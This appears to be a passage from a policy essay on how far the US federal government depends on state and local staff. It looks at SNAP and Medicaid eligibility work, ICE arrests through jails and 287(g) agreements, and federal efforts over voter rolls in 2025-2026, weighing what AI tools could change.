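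The charge may also weaken the federal government's bargaining position. Chohlas-Wood notes that some states have considered leaving SNAP to avoid it. In the bargaining model, the charge reduces *g*, the amount a state gains by cooperating. If *g* fell from 25 to 10 while the replacement option stayed poor and expensive, the concession the state could win would rise from 25 to 32.5. The department still could not do the work itself. Cheap AI that lowered a state's error rate would restore much of what the state gains from SNAP, and the state would still run the program.

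### Medicaid work requirements

The 2025 budget law also requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, volunteer or train for at least 80 hours a month, unless they study at least half-time or qualify for an exemption such as serious illness. The requirement was due to take effect nationwide on January 1, 2027, and the states have to find out who meets it.

By June 2026, states were spending millions of dollars on eligibility systems and ways to verify people's circumstances, according to Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026). That month, the federal rules for Medicaid work requirements upended months of this work, according to Pradhan and Liss (2026) in *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*. At the end of October, Louisiana still did not know how to verify which recipients were in school,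 and Missouri could not automatically identify people with medical conditions that prevented them from working, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026).

Two weeks later the Trump administration relented and let states take until June 30, 2027 to test and improve their systems, without removing anyone from Medicaid for failing to meet the requirement (Landi 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). Republicans govern both Louisiana and Missouri, so resistance to the president's policy probably does not explain why the two states were not ready. Their unfinished systems limited what the federal government could do, much as the states' old computers had in 2020.

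States have also used their discretion to be stricter than federal rules require. Those rules let states take a recipient's word for some things in the first year, but at least six states are demanding documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). Someone too frail to work may be unable to afford the doctor's visit needed to prove it.

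AI could help with much of the checking. It could read a photo of a payslip, search medical claims for a relevant diagnosis, or call a recipient whose records were incomplete. This might have prevented some of the coverage losses in Arkansas in 2018, when more than 18,000 people lost Medicaid within months of the state introducing a work requirement. Researchers at Harvard later found that over 95 percent of the people the requirement targeted had met it or should have been exempt, and that many had not known about it or had struggled to report their hours. But AI cannot find a diagnosis that no doctor has made, or look up enrolments at a college that does not share its records.

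The federal government gave the states more time and left this checking to them. It could have tried to centralize the work, since it already runs HealthCare.gov and can see some wage and benefit records.

### Why tests and deployments give different impressions

An error rate of 2 percent, though excellent in most tests of AI, would mean wrong decisions for 800,000 people in a programme with 40 million recipients, about the size of SNAP. Each of them might lose money for food, or spend money they later have to repay.

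The arithmetic is worse for fraud. Suppose 1 percent of the 40 million recipients (400,000 people) cheat, and an AI system catches them all. If it also wrongly accuses 2 percent of the honest recipients, that adds 792,000 people, two thirds of everyone it flags. An agency that treated each flag as a finding of fraud, as Michigan did, would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, even with a system this accurate.

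Human caseworkers already make mistakes on this scale. In the 2024 fiscal year, states' overpayments and underpayments came to about 11 percent of SNAP benefits. Magesh and colleagues cite a 44 percent error rate for SNAP denials, which probably includes procedural faults such as unclear notices. An AI system that got only 2 percent of cases wrong would be much more accurate. But a central system would misread the same kind of payslip in every state until somebody noticed, whereas caseworkers in different offices make different mistakes. The shared error would be easier to correct, but it could do far more harm before it was found.

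A model that scores well on tests can still be disappointing in use. Test designers usually give the model a clean file, or a simulated client who replies at once and truthfully, while real claimants misplace letters, give up after an hour on hold or do not know which facts matter. The model that scores best on a public test may also be one that an agency is not allowed to use on confidential records, as in Colorado.

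What the public knows about deployments is skewed the other way, toward failures. A system that wrongly accuses 20,000 people leads to court cases and news coverage, but one that sorts the post correctly gets little attention. The best-known disasters also date from a time when automation meant fixed formulas. They are much better evidence of how governments acted, by ignoring legal advice and making appeals difficult, than of what AI can do now.

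Agencies would provide better evidence if they published the error rates of their AI systems alongside those of their staff. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* says that agencies each run their own evaluations and cannot compare the results. The lack of comparable figures affects bargaining as well as the quality of the service. If a president announced that a federal AI system was ready to replace a state's caseworkers, the governor would have little evidence to judge whether the threat was real.

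## US immigration enforcement since 2025

Immigration enforcement shows more clearly than benefits work how far a national government can manage without local help, because since January 2025 the federal government has tried to arrest far more immigrants both with that help and without it. Immigration law is federal, and a federal agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), arrests people inside the country for breaking it. Money has hardly been a constraint. Congress committed $261 billion to enforcement by the Department of Homeland Security in budget laws of July 2025 and June 2026, including about $113 billion for ICE, according to the *July 2026 Updated Memo on DHS Funding* (2026) from FWD.us, which campaigns for immigrants and against mass deportation. ICE also has new surveillance and AI tools. Some states require their police to help ICE and others restrict that help, so researchers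 can compare the results.

ICE made just over 8,000 arrests in the month before President Trump returned to office and 49,571 in July 2026, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE arrests jumped to nearly 50,000 in July* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security announced nearly 51,000 for August, which The Marshall Project's *Inside the ‘Shadow Surge’ Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights* describes as the highest monthly total on record. Arrests had earlier passed 40,000 in December 2025, then fallen to 29,241 in February after federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti during Operation Metro Surge in Minnesota.

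### How a jail hands someone over to ICE

When police in a small city arrest a man for driving without a licence, the jail sends his fingerprints to the FBI to check for a criminal record, and they reach ICE as they did under Secure Communities. ICE therefore learns automatically of everyone police take into custody, as the *State Map on Immigration Enforcement* (2026) from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (ILRC), an immigrants' rights group, explains. A sheriff who does not want to cooperate with ICE cannot easily prevent this, because the jail needs the FBI's criminal record check.

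If an ICE officer believes the man can be deported, the officer sends the jail a form called a *detainer*. According to Judicial Watch, a conservative activist group, the officer uses it to ask the jail to tell ICE before releasing him and to hold him for up to 48 hours longer than it otherwise would. If the jail agrees, an ICE officer collects him and takes him to immigration detention.

A detainer is ICE's request that a jail keep holding someone. An ICE officer issues it without asking a judge, and courts have ruled that states and cities may refuse it. According to Third Way's *Sanctuary Isn't What You Think*, every police force in the country honours a detainer that comes with a judge's warrant. The disputes are about detainers without a warrant, because a jail that holds someone solely at ICE's request may later have to pay damages.

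For most of the past decade, between 70 and 75 percent of ICE's arrests inside the country were handovers from jails and prisons. Under President Biden, ICE often declined to take people who had no serious conviction (Blair and Hausman 2026, *Immigration Enforcement in the First Nine Months of the Second Trump Administration*). When the new administration dropped those priorities, it could take many more people from the same jails without any sheriff having to change policy.

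### How local police become immigration officers

A *287(g) agreement*, named after a section of immigration law that Congress added in 1996, gives state or local officers some federal immigration powers. A sheriff or police chief signs the agreement and nominates officers. ICE trains them, and they use the powers in their normal jobs.

Two versions of the agreement apply inside jails, where the officers question prisoners about their immigration status or serve ICE's warrants on them. The *task force* version applies on the street, so a deputy who has stopped a car for speeding can ask the driver about immigration status, detain him on suspicion of being in the country illegally, and turn him over to ICE. An immigration lawyer told The Marshall Project that people stopped this way in Florida often go to ICE without being booked into a jail or seeing a judge.

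The federal government dropped the task force version in 2012, after the Justice Department found racial profiling in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona. Trump revived it on his first day back in office. Silveira and Rose (2026) report in *Force Multiplied*, a study for FWD.us, that more than 1,850 agencies in 30 states and two territories had joined by October 2026. They estimate that ICE has deputized over 29,000 state and local officers, with a plausible range of 26,000 to 33,000. ICE itself employs 11,600 deportation officers.

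ICE pays for this help. It has announced stipends of $60,000 a year for each deputized officer, and offers start-up money and bonuses for meeting arrest targets. Silveira and Rose calculate that agencies can claim at least $2 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. Police departments had rarely applied for 287(g) agreements before, but FWD.us' *Force Multiplier* reports that sign-ups for the task force version climbed sharply after ICE announced the first payments. It counted 764 agreements in February 2026. Four out of five participating agencies serve places with fewer than 50,000 people, where $60,000 can make a real difference to a police budget.

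The 29,000 local officers outnumber the 11,600 federal ones but do far less of the work, because they spend most of their time on ordinary policing. ICE's state and local partners made 6,500 arrests in July, or 13 percent of the total, up from less than 5 percent a year earlier. Even if only 20,000 local officers had been deputized by then, they made about one arrest for every three officers that month.

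Silveira and Rose report that in some states, state and local police made over half of the summer's immigration arrests. In Butler County, Ohio, ICE has trained 44 sheriff's deputies, about a quarter of the sheriff's law enforcement staff, and other local police call them when they want someone's immigration status checked. Hamilton, the county seat, has fewer than 65,000 residents but has had more immigration arrests in 2026 than anywhere else in Ohio. Nearly all of those arrests came through 287(g) agreements.

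### Why the administration says it needs local help

Tom Homan, the president's border czar, gave a practical reason in an interview published as the Washington Examiner's *Transcript*. One agent can arrest a man in a jail, he said, but if the jail lets him go, ICE has to send six or seven agents to find him. Arresting someone at home is also more dangerous, because he may have weapons there. In Minneapolis, where protesters followed the agents, ICE had to add a security team, which brought the total to about a dozen.

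Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wants local help so that ICE can make arrests faster. If every county sheriff in the room took part, he told a sheriffs' conference, "think how much faster those arrests would move up" (*How ICE Is Using Local Police for Immigration Arrests*, 2026). His department also described its agreements with local police to NPR as a way to catch criminals (GBH, *Little-used ICE agreements with local police have exploded under Trump*, 2026). But more than half of the people ICE arrested in July had no conviction and faced no charge, so catching criminals explains only part of what it does.

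Homan has an interest in overstating the labour that refusal adds, but his account is plausible. As a rough estimate, each arrest takes at least six times as many officers without the jail's help, so *R*, the cost of acting alone in the bargaining model, is high, and hostile residents raise it further.

Still, the federal government has shown that it can make many more arrests by itself. Blair and Hausman, who run a project that obtains ICE's records through the courts, found that transfers from jails and prisons roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the autumn of 2025. Arrests elsewhere, mostly on the street, increased more than elevenfold. ICE's partners made only a small share of arrests that autumn, so federal officers must have made most of the additional ones.

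By July 2026 about half of all arrests were made in the community and half were handovers of people already in custody. If three quarters of the 8,000 arrests in December 2024 were handovers, monthly handovers have since risen by about 19,000 and monthly community arrests by about 23,000. Both routes therefore contributed substantially to the increase, and local jails have supplied far more people than deputized officers have.

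Deputized officers also do not account for most of the rise in the summer of 2026. Researchers estimated that about 10 percent of the people detained in January came through 287(g) agreements. If that share still held in February, ICE's partners made about 3,600 more arrests in July than in February, while the monthly total grew by over 20,000. Some of those 3,600 people would probably have ended up in jail, and then in ICE custody, even without an agreement. ICE had also hired many more officers by then and had begun arresting Haitians who had lost their protection from deportation.

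But the administration has remained well short of its target of deporting a million people a year. Blair and Hausman estimated that, at the pace of autumn 2025, fewer than 300,000 people a year would be deported after an arrest inside the country.

### States that help and states that refuse

The Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns to reduce imprisonment, has compared states by how they treat detainers. Its *Cooperation with ICE doesn’t stop community arrests* (2026), by Jacob Kang-Brown and Brian Nam-Sonenstein, finds that states which refuse detainers have had fewer immigration arrests overall, but that ICE made large numbers of community arrests whether or not a state cooperated. The group's earlier briefing, *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments*, credits Illinois, New York and Oregon with keeping arrests down. New Jersey had less success. It banned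 formal agreements but let federal agents into its jails informally, and ICE took hundreds of people from them.

The news organization Stateline found a similar pattern when it ranked the states by arrests per noncitizen resident between January 20, 2025 and March 10, 2026 (*Sanctuary policies are keeping prisoners in local jails away from ICE*, News From The States).

| State | Policy on handing over prisoners | Rate of arrests in local jails | Rate of street arrests |
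|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | Cooperates | Among the five highest | Highest |
| Florida | Cooperates | In between | 40th |
| Minnesota | Restricts | In between | Among the ten highest |
| Washington | Restricts | Among the five lowest | About the same as Florida |
| Connecticut | Restricts | Among the five lowest | Lower than Florida |

Washington and Connecticut did not have unusually many street arrests, so federal officers there were not simply making up for the people they could not collect from jails. Minnesota did have unusually many, but only because of Operation Metro Surge. News From The States' *ICE arrests in Minnesota return to pre-surge levels* (2026) reports that by July 2026 arrests in Minnesota had fallen back to their level before the operation, while arrests in the rest of the country were rising sharply. The federal government could replace local cooperation for a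 couple of months, at great expense, but most of the effect disappeared when the officers left.

The comparison between states has several weaknesses. West Virginia has so few noncitizens, about 17,100, that a few hundred arrests in one January 2026 operation were enough to change its rank. Stateline also divided by all noncitizens, most of whom are in the country legally, because nobody has an exact count of those ICE could deport. States that cooperate also differ in other ways. ICE arrested more than 94,000 people in Texas over the same period, nearly three times as many as in California, although California has more unauthorized immigrants, according to the Washington Examiner's *State by state*. Texas hands people over readily, but it also has a long border with Mexico and more immigration detention space than any other state. Despite its restrictions, California was among the four states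 with the most arrests in July.

Even states described as refusing to cooperate with ICE give it some help. A New York Times review carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that monthly transfers from state or local custody to ICE had risen sharply in 17 of the 18 states Trump had singled out as uncooperative. In 12 of them, transfers had more than doubled since Biden's last year. Most of these states hand over people convicted of serious crimes, and ICE was probably also requesting people it would not have sought before 2025. A state that strictly limits handovers can therefore see them rise and still make far fewer than it would under looser rules.

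Following one state over time avoids some of these problems. Kocher (2026), in *Increase in ICE Detainer Requests Follows Georgia’s HB 1105*, studied a Georgia law that required local jails to cooperate with ICE, and found that ICE sent them more detainers afterwards. This is consistent with ICE sending more requests where it expects jails to comply. But ICE decides how many detainers to send, and it has become far more active everywhere since the law passed in 2024, so the law cannot account for the whole increase.

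None of these studies is conclusive, but the low rate of jail arrests in the strictest states is hard to explain in any other way. A lack of information doesn't explain it, because ICE receives fingerprints from jails in Oregon just as it does from jails in Alabama. Between October 2022 and February 2025, ICE recorded more than 26,000 cases in which a jail declined a detainer or gave too little notice of a release, according to Vaughan (2026) of the Center for Immigration Studies, who obtained the records. More than half were in California. In each case, ICE already knew from software who the person was and where to find them, but the local jail still decided whether ICE could easily make the arrest. Monitoring in this part of the work is already about as complete as it can be, and it has not removed the jail's discretion.

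### What ICE's AI tools do

ICE head Todd Lyons named three AI tools in his testimony to Congress, *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget for the U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (Lyons, 2026). One handles I-9 forms, which employers use to show their staff may legally work. Another sorts tips from the public. The third, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting Enforcement, gathers records about people ICE may want to arrest and helps officers work out where they live. Officers can also photograph someone's face with a phone and use an app to compare it with government pictures.

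The data company Palantir supplies ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to bring much of this together. Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir’s ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law* describes it as a system for "end-to-end automated enforcement". It can help choose targets and track cases, but "end-to-end" is an exaggeration as long as people have to make the arrests, drive the vans and guard the detention centres.

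ICE has trouble finding people, and AI could help a lot. When Trump returned to office, well over a million people already had final deportation orders and were not in detention. ICE had their names but often no current address. In 2025 it asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, but the tax agency could match only about 47,000. A federal judge halted the sharing in November. More capable software could extract more from poor records, but it could not supply a current address that nobody had recorded.

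Officers use facial recognition later, when they are already standing in front of someone. It can replace a phone call to a colleague who has database access, or a trip to an office to take fingerprints. It saves time on each encounter and lets an officer with little training check a person's identity. This makes officers more useful, including a deputized one from a small town in Missouri.

We have no good public evidence of how many arrests the tools have produced. Lyons credited them with better leads and decisions but gave no numbers, and no published study appears to have separated their effect from those of more officers and more detention space. Their effect should be easiest to see in states that refuse detainers, where ICE most needs another way to find people. If the tools were a good substitute for local help, street arrests in Washington and Connecticut should have risen towards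 the level of arrests in states that cooperate fully. By March 2026 they had not, but ICE was still introducing some of the tools and may have sent most of its officers elsewhere.

In *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, Fordham University law professor Sharma (2026) argues that automated immigration enforcement escapes the institutions that should hold it to account. Sharma is concerned more with who controls the system than with the number of arrests. In earlier work, Sharma and other scholars described the companies that build the tools as a third governing power between the federal government and the states, because they turn policy into code and so influence whom ICE flags and detains. A state can forbid its police to help ICE but has much less say over a private company that sells data. The companies' influence is a reason to worry about the tools even if they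 have added few arrests.

### Whether buying local labour shows that the technology fell short

The administration had AI tools and more than a hundred billion dollars for ICE, but it chose to pay thousands of small-town police officers. The price is some evidence that the technology could not do the job. If ICE's partners kept making 6,500 arrests a month, $60,000 for each deputized officer would come to between $15,000 and $22,000 per arrest, depending on how many officers there were in July. An agency that could get the same arrests from software would be unlikely to pay that much.

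ICE had enough money to pay for both software and local police, so it did not have to choose between them. It also hired 11,000 officers and agents, acquired more than 11,000 vehicles and paid for tens of thousands of detention beds. Its spending on local police shows that it expected them to help, but not that it had tried to manage without them and failed.

The tools may even have made local officers more valuable to ICE, just as the tablets in Madina made tax collectors more valuable to their government. A sheriff's deputy could be more useful to ICE with a phone that can check a driver's identity.

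State and local officers can also enforce state traffic laws, an authority that ICE's own officers mostly lack and that AI cannot give them. A state trooper can pull a car over for a broken light or an expired registration, whereas an immigration officer normally needs a reason to suspect that someone in the car is in the country illegally. Under a task force agreement, the same trooper has both powers. Texas and Florida have directed their state troopers to do immigration work, and together they accounted for nearly 20,000 of July's arrests.

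The administration may also have wanted local police partly for a political reason, which a comparison of labour and software would not capture. A traffic stop by a familiar local force attracts much less attention than an ICE operation. Mullin promised at his confirmation hearing to keep ICE out of the headlines, after a winter in which videos of masked agents had turned many voters against the operation in Minneapolis. Mark Krikorian, who heads the Center for Immigration Studies and supports the policy, said the earlier tactics were alienating people who otherwise liked the idea of enforcing immigration law.

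The evidence suggests only that local help was still useful to ICE with the tools it had in 2025 and 2026. ICE made fewer arrests in the states that withheld that help. It is unknown how much better the tools would have to be to make local help unnecessary, but most of what ICE gained from local officers was not desk work but physical custody of a person or the legal power to stop one.

### Who could bargain, and who did

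Local police have won concessions from federal agencies by withdrawing their help. In 2019 an Atlanta officer on a federal fugitive task force shot an unarmed man. The officer wore no body camera because federal policy did not allow one. The city asked for an exception and, when the federal government refused, withdrew its roughly 25 officers from all federal task forces. Several Minnesota agencies also withdrew officers from a federal task force. Within a year the Justice Department changed the policy, as the Brennan Center recounts.

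A typical agency in the 287(g) programme could not do this. Agencies average about 16 deputized officers each, so one town's departure would barely affect ICE. Many agencies would also lose money they have come to rely on if they left. Butler County's sheriff expects $20 million from the federal government this year, and about 4,700 immigration detainees have passed through his jail in 18 months.

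State governments have much more leverage, since a legislature can keep every police force in the state out of the programme at once. Texas has the most, because it accounted for a quarter of July's arrests. ICE would struggle to keep up its arrest numbers if the governor withdrew the state's troopers and closed its jails to ICE. So far Texas has had no reason to use this leverage, because its governor wants the same policy as the president.

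The administration has used threats as well as money to press states that refuse to cooperate. Homan said in 2025 that he would "flood the zone" in sanctuary cities, and in May 2026 he warned New York that new limits on cooperation would bring more agents and more arrests in its neighbourhoods, according to Bloomberg Government's *Border Czar Sees NY ICE Surge as Hochul Pushes Cooperation Curbs* (2026). In Minnesota he offered to move agents elsewhere if local governments gave ICE access to their jails or let it deputize their police. The offer is worth taking for a governor only if the agents then stay away. The Prison Policy Initiative calls it a false bargain, because ICE kept making community arrests in states that had already given it everything it asked for. Florida's low rate of street arrests up to March 2026 suggests that some cooperating states did face less street enforcement,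 but seven of the ten states with the highest rates were also cooperating.

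## Who registers voters and counts votes

Federal officers can arrest immigrants without a sheriff's help, although each arrest then takes more officers. But no federal agency registers voters or counts votes, so a president would have no staff to run an election without local help. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration mainly used data to try to influence how states ran elections. It sought voter records, compared them with federal databases, and told states which voters it suspected of being noncitizens.

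### From registration to certification

An election for Congress has five main steps, and local or state officials carry out all of them.

| Step | Who does it | Could software do it centrally? | Would the result have legal force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Counties, towns or a state office | Mostly, if it had the states' records | Only if a state or local official changed the roll |
| Ballots | Local officials | It could lay them out and address them, but people must print, send and hand them out | Only if state law accepted the ballots |
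| Counting | Local officials, mostly with scanners | It could add up totals, but people must handle the paper | Only if the state adopted the totals |
| Audit | Local and state officials | It could choose the sample and do the sums | Only if state law provided for it |
| Certification | County and state boards or officials | It could prepare the document | Only with the signatures that state law requires |

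Central software could take over registration more easily than any other step, because registration is nearly all desk work. But if a federal computer flags a voter as ineligible, the voter stays on the roll until a state or local official removes the name.

Software already counts most American votes, because local officials feed paper ballots through scanners. Adding up the results nationally is also easy. The Associated Press, a news agency, does this on election night using figures released by counties, and often names a winner weeks before the state certifies one. Most people treat its announcement as the result, but it doesn't legally entitle anyone to a seat in Congress. A federal agency could copy the system, but its totals would have no more legal force.

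The counties also keep the paper ballots. In a *risk-limiting audit*, which some states use, officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until there is little chance that a wrong outcome would go unnoticed. If they limit that chance to 5 percent, the simplest version needs an average of about 6/*m*² ballots in a two-candidate race, where *m* is the winner's margin as a share of the vote. A 10-point margin requires about 600 ballots and a 2-point margin about 15,000, regardless of the state's size. Software can choose which ballots to check, but a person has to find each one in its box.

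Counties can expose a false total from Washington as long as they hold the ballots. Federal agents can seize ballots with a search warrant, as the FBI did in Fulton County, Georgia, in January 2026, but those ballots were from the 2020 election, whose result Georgia had certified five years earlier.

State laws generally require local officials to certify a completed count, which limits their discretion. In 2022 the supervisors of Cochise County, Arizona, refused to certify theirs until a judge ordered them to. For seats in Congress, a national body makes the final decision, because each house judges disputes over its own members' elections, and the president has no part in the process.

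### The demand for voter rolls

The Justice Department asked states for their complete voter rolls, including driving licence and Social Security numbers. By mid-January 2026, it had sued 23 states and Washington, D.C., for refusing, according to Michigan Public (2026). Each of these states was led by Democrats or had voted against Trump in 2020. The department argued that it needed the rolls to check whether states were maintaining them properly. This argument had some basis, because federal law requires states to make a reasonable effort to remove voters who have died or moved away.

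Judges rejected it anyway. Judge David Carter dismissed the suit against California in January. By June the department had filed 31 such suits and was on a losing streak, according to *A court blocked Trump’s attack on mail voting* from Democracy Docket, a news site that openly opposes the administration's election policies. In October a federal judge in Washington struck down the whole policy of collecting unredacted voter records to check them against immigration databases. The judge reasoned that the voting laws the department relied on were meant to protect the right to vote, Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports. Three weeks before the election, News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) concluded that the effort had mostly failed.

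The president had also tried to set election rules by executive order. In January Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked a provision under which certain federal agencies would have asked people about their citizenship when handing out registration forms. She held that the constitution gives authority over elections to the states and, to an extent, Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Judge blocks additional citizenship provisions* (2026).

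### How SAVE checks citizenship

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already had a tool for checking voters' citizenship, called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). Government agencies use it to avoid paying benefits to people whose immigration status disqualifies them. Before 2025, according to the Brennan Center, election offices had to check people one at a time, entering each person's immigration number, name and date of birth. If SAVE could not confirm that the person was a citizen, the office had to request a manual search of other records.

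The administration's 2025 overhaul of SAVE made it much easier for a state to check its whole voter roll, including by Social Security number. At least 25 states have used it to check at least 67 million registrations since April 2025, according to The Journal. States had been running these checks for months when DHS published its official notice of the modified system, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, in October 2025.

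Many errors come from old records. A child who arrives with a green card can become a citizen automatically through a parent, but the federal database may still list the child as a green card holder. Someone born abroad as an American citizen may never have obtained an official record of citizenship. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the agency running SAVE told Congress the system was highly accurate, but that the accuracy rate it gave applies to manual checks by its staff after the system flags someone who claims to be a citizen.

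The automatic flags are much less reliable. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that a study of four jurisdictions with detailed data by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that SAVE had wrongly identified at least one in five voters as noncitizens. This must mean one in five of the voters it flagged, because the mistakes numbered in the hundreds. The center judged SAVE a poor sole test of citizenship but a valuable first screen. It can reduce a roll of millions to a list short enough for officials to check by hand.

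None of the accounts cited here shows that the matching used AI. Comparing numbers, names and dates of birth needs only ordinary database software, and federal employees reviewed the doubtful cases.

In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the overhaul, partly because Texas had used SAVE to flag several voters who were citizens, according to The Texas Tribune. In early September an appeals court refused to revive it immediately (Rivas, *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*, 2026), but later that month the Supreme Court restored states' access. Election experts expected little immediate effect, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026), and the administration's campaign had produced no large purges. One reason is probably that federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days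 before a federal election.

SAVE's mistakes did affect voters in states where officials wanted to use it. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became an American citizen more than a decade ago, had his registration in Denton, Texas, temporarily cancelled after the state voluntarily ran its voter roll through the system. Local control protects voters from a federal mistake only if local officials check the results before acting on them.

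### Lists for Nevada and California

In the summer of 2026 the administration went further and began telling states which voters it suspected of being noncitizens. It told Nevada that the state's roll could include 15,903 of them. *Trump admin quietly walks back claim of 16K noncitizens voting in Nevada* (Mueller, 2026) cites a recording, obtained through a public records request, of an August 13 meeting where federal officials explained the number. They called it a "ceiling" and said they had so far identified 185 potential noncitizens, just over 1 percent of the total. One of them later denied by email that the agency had reduced its estimate, saying it was still reviewing more than 14,000 names.

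Nevada checked its registration records and found no evidence that any of the 185 voters flagged by the federal government was a noncitizen. But the federal government had sent only voter numbers, without names or dates of birth, and two Nevadans in different counties could have the same number because the state had recently changed its registration system. State officials admitted they might be looking at the wrong people (Neugeboren, 2026, *185 noncitizen voters flagged by Trump admin in Nevada are likely citizens*). The 185 may therefore include some noncitizens, but Nevada had no good basis for removing anybody from the rolls.

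On October 20 several Democratic Party organizations and leaders, including the party's Senate campaign committee (DSCC), sued the president. DSCC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the Nevada list shrank from nearly 16,000 names to 185, and that the administration gave California 48 hours to withhold ballots from more than 20,000 registered voters or set those ballots aside uncounted. According to the complaint, the Los Angeles County registrar checked a sample of the names and found that many registrations had already been cancelled and that more than a quarter of the people had listed a birthplace in the United States.

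The people making these allegations have an interest in the election. The two Nevada numbers match what federal officials said, although "shrank" is disputable because most of the names were still under review. The California errors come from a court filing by the other side in a related case. Voters report their own birthplace on registration forms, so it is evidence of citizenship but not proof.

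The administration said it was enforcing federal law and helping states find people who are not eligible to vote. Some noncitizens do vote. New Jersey removed 6,600 noncitizens from its roll in July after a software fault, and an initial investigation found that 400 of them had voted. This gives the administration a fair argument for checking the rolls, but it is weak evidence that noncitizens decide elections, because New Jersey has more than six million registered voters.

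In court, the administration asked only that California keep the suspected noncitizens' ballots separate while the case continued. Judge Carter refused on October 28. He criticized the government for failing to explain clearly how it had made the list (Sabalow (2026), in *Federal judge cites 'attempted election interference'; rejects setting aside California ballots*). He also thought the request violated the states' control over their elections, and wrote that "Once a vote is segregated, lasting harm has occurred." An appeals court also refused, as did the Supreme Court on November 2, the day before the election (Gooding (2026), in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's demand to set aside California ballots*).

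Better software could have answered only the first of Carter's objections. With AI, the government might have read thousands of immigration files in days and sent a far more accurate list. A state official would have found it harder to defend ignoring it, in court or to voters. But the president would still have had no authority to set the ballots aside. In the bargaining model, *q* would have stayed close to zero however good the list was, because only state and local officials could act on it.

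### Making a list and acting on it

The administration could use its own staff and computers to compare the records it could get. Most states release a version of their voter roll to the public, so they could not withhold all of their records. But most of the administration's plans then required someone else to act.

| Federal plan | Who had to act | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Collect complete voter rolls | State officials, by handing them over | Dismissed the suit against California in January and struck down the policy in October |
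| Check rolls through the expanded SAVE | State officials, by sending names and acting on the answers | Blocked the overhaul in June, but the Supreme Court gave states access in September |
| Send states lists of suspected noncitizens | Federal staff to make the lists, state officials to use them | Declined to stop it in May, but stopped it just before the election |
| Set aside ballots in California | County officials | Refused at all three levels |
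| Limit who receives a ballot by mail | The Postal Service | Blocked it for 23 states by July, and again in September |

Hours before the polls opened, Judge Tanya Chutkan ordered the administration to stop sending the lists to officials who register voters, process ballots or certify results. She still let federal agencies answer individual SAVE requests and prosecute crimes, according to *Trump's DOJ Blocked From Sending 'Noncitizen' Voter Lists* (Matthews, 2026). *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes* (Knutson, 2026) reports that she found the administration had probably broken privacy and rulemaking law by both creating and sending the lists. Her order was preliminary, and in May another judge, Carl Nichols, had declined to block the department from compiling and distributing lists (The New York Times, 2026). Judge James Boasberg separately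 barred the administration from demanding that California change its procedures because of the lists.

Trump's plan for mail ballots came closest to bypassing local officials. In March he ordered the creation of a federal list of eligible voters and told the Postal Service to deliver mail ballots only to people on it. In June the Postal Service submitted a plan that would let it refuse to deliver ballots in states that did not share their voter rolls. County clerks could still have printed and addressed ballots, but many voters would never have received them. In states such as Oregon, where nearly everyone votes by mail, clerks would have had only weeks to find another way to get ballots to millions of people.

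This plan would have reversed the usual dependence because it relied on a national service that local officials already needed. A judge halted the order in June, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in July for the 23 states that had sued (Bynum, 2026, *US appeals court upholds injunction that blocks Trump's order*). Without those rulings, the administration could have used a simple list and the postal service to decide who voted by mail, without AI.

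### Threats, investigations and the result

State officials could refuse to use the lists, but at personal risk. In mid-October Trump wrote of California's officials that "They will all go to jail for a long period of time!!!" A judge told the administration to stop threatening election officials. Days later, the Justice Department sent letters warning every state that officials who did not keep their election records could be prosecuted (Huseman 2026, *Days before midterms, DOJ sends another warning of criminal prosecution*). Federal law requires officials to keep those records for 22 months, but experts questioned why the letters came just before the election.

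In the bargaining model, such threats make refusing worse for the official, much as threats to school funding do for a state. A county clerk has much less money for lawyers than a state does, so even a weak threat of prosecution can frighten a clerk. No one knows how many officials quietly changed what they did. *Sharing the Facts About Federal Interference in the 2026 Election* (2026), by the States United Democracy Center, a group that supports state election officials, notes that leaders of both parties defended their states' authority.

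The administration also used its own investigators to look for noncitizen voters, but they struggled to find many. Federal agents had hundreds of leads in Minnesota. In March the state's second-ranking federal prosecutor, a former Republican candidate for Congress, reported that his office had subpoenaed records on about 130 people and that only one person had been referred for prosecution. He called the process "dysfunctional" (Fifield, 2026, *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters*). The agents had flooded local election offices with requests for voting histories, so even an investigation run from Washington depended on county staff to look up records. AI could sort leads faster, but judging by the Minnesota figures, a shortage of real cases was a larger problem than a shortage of labour.

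Nationwide, the administration deployed hundreds of investigators and lawyers, and about 160 people had been arrested for voter fraud by late September. *Supreme Court declines to hear Trump's California 20,000 ballot case* (Sabalow and Olmos, 2026) reported that prosecutors in California charged several noncitizens around the time of the Court's decision on the ballots.

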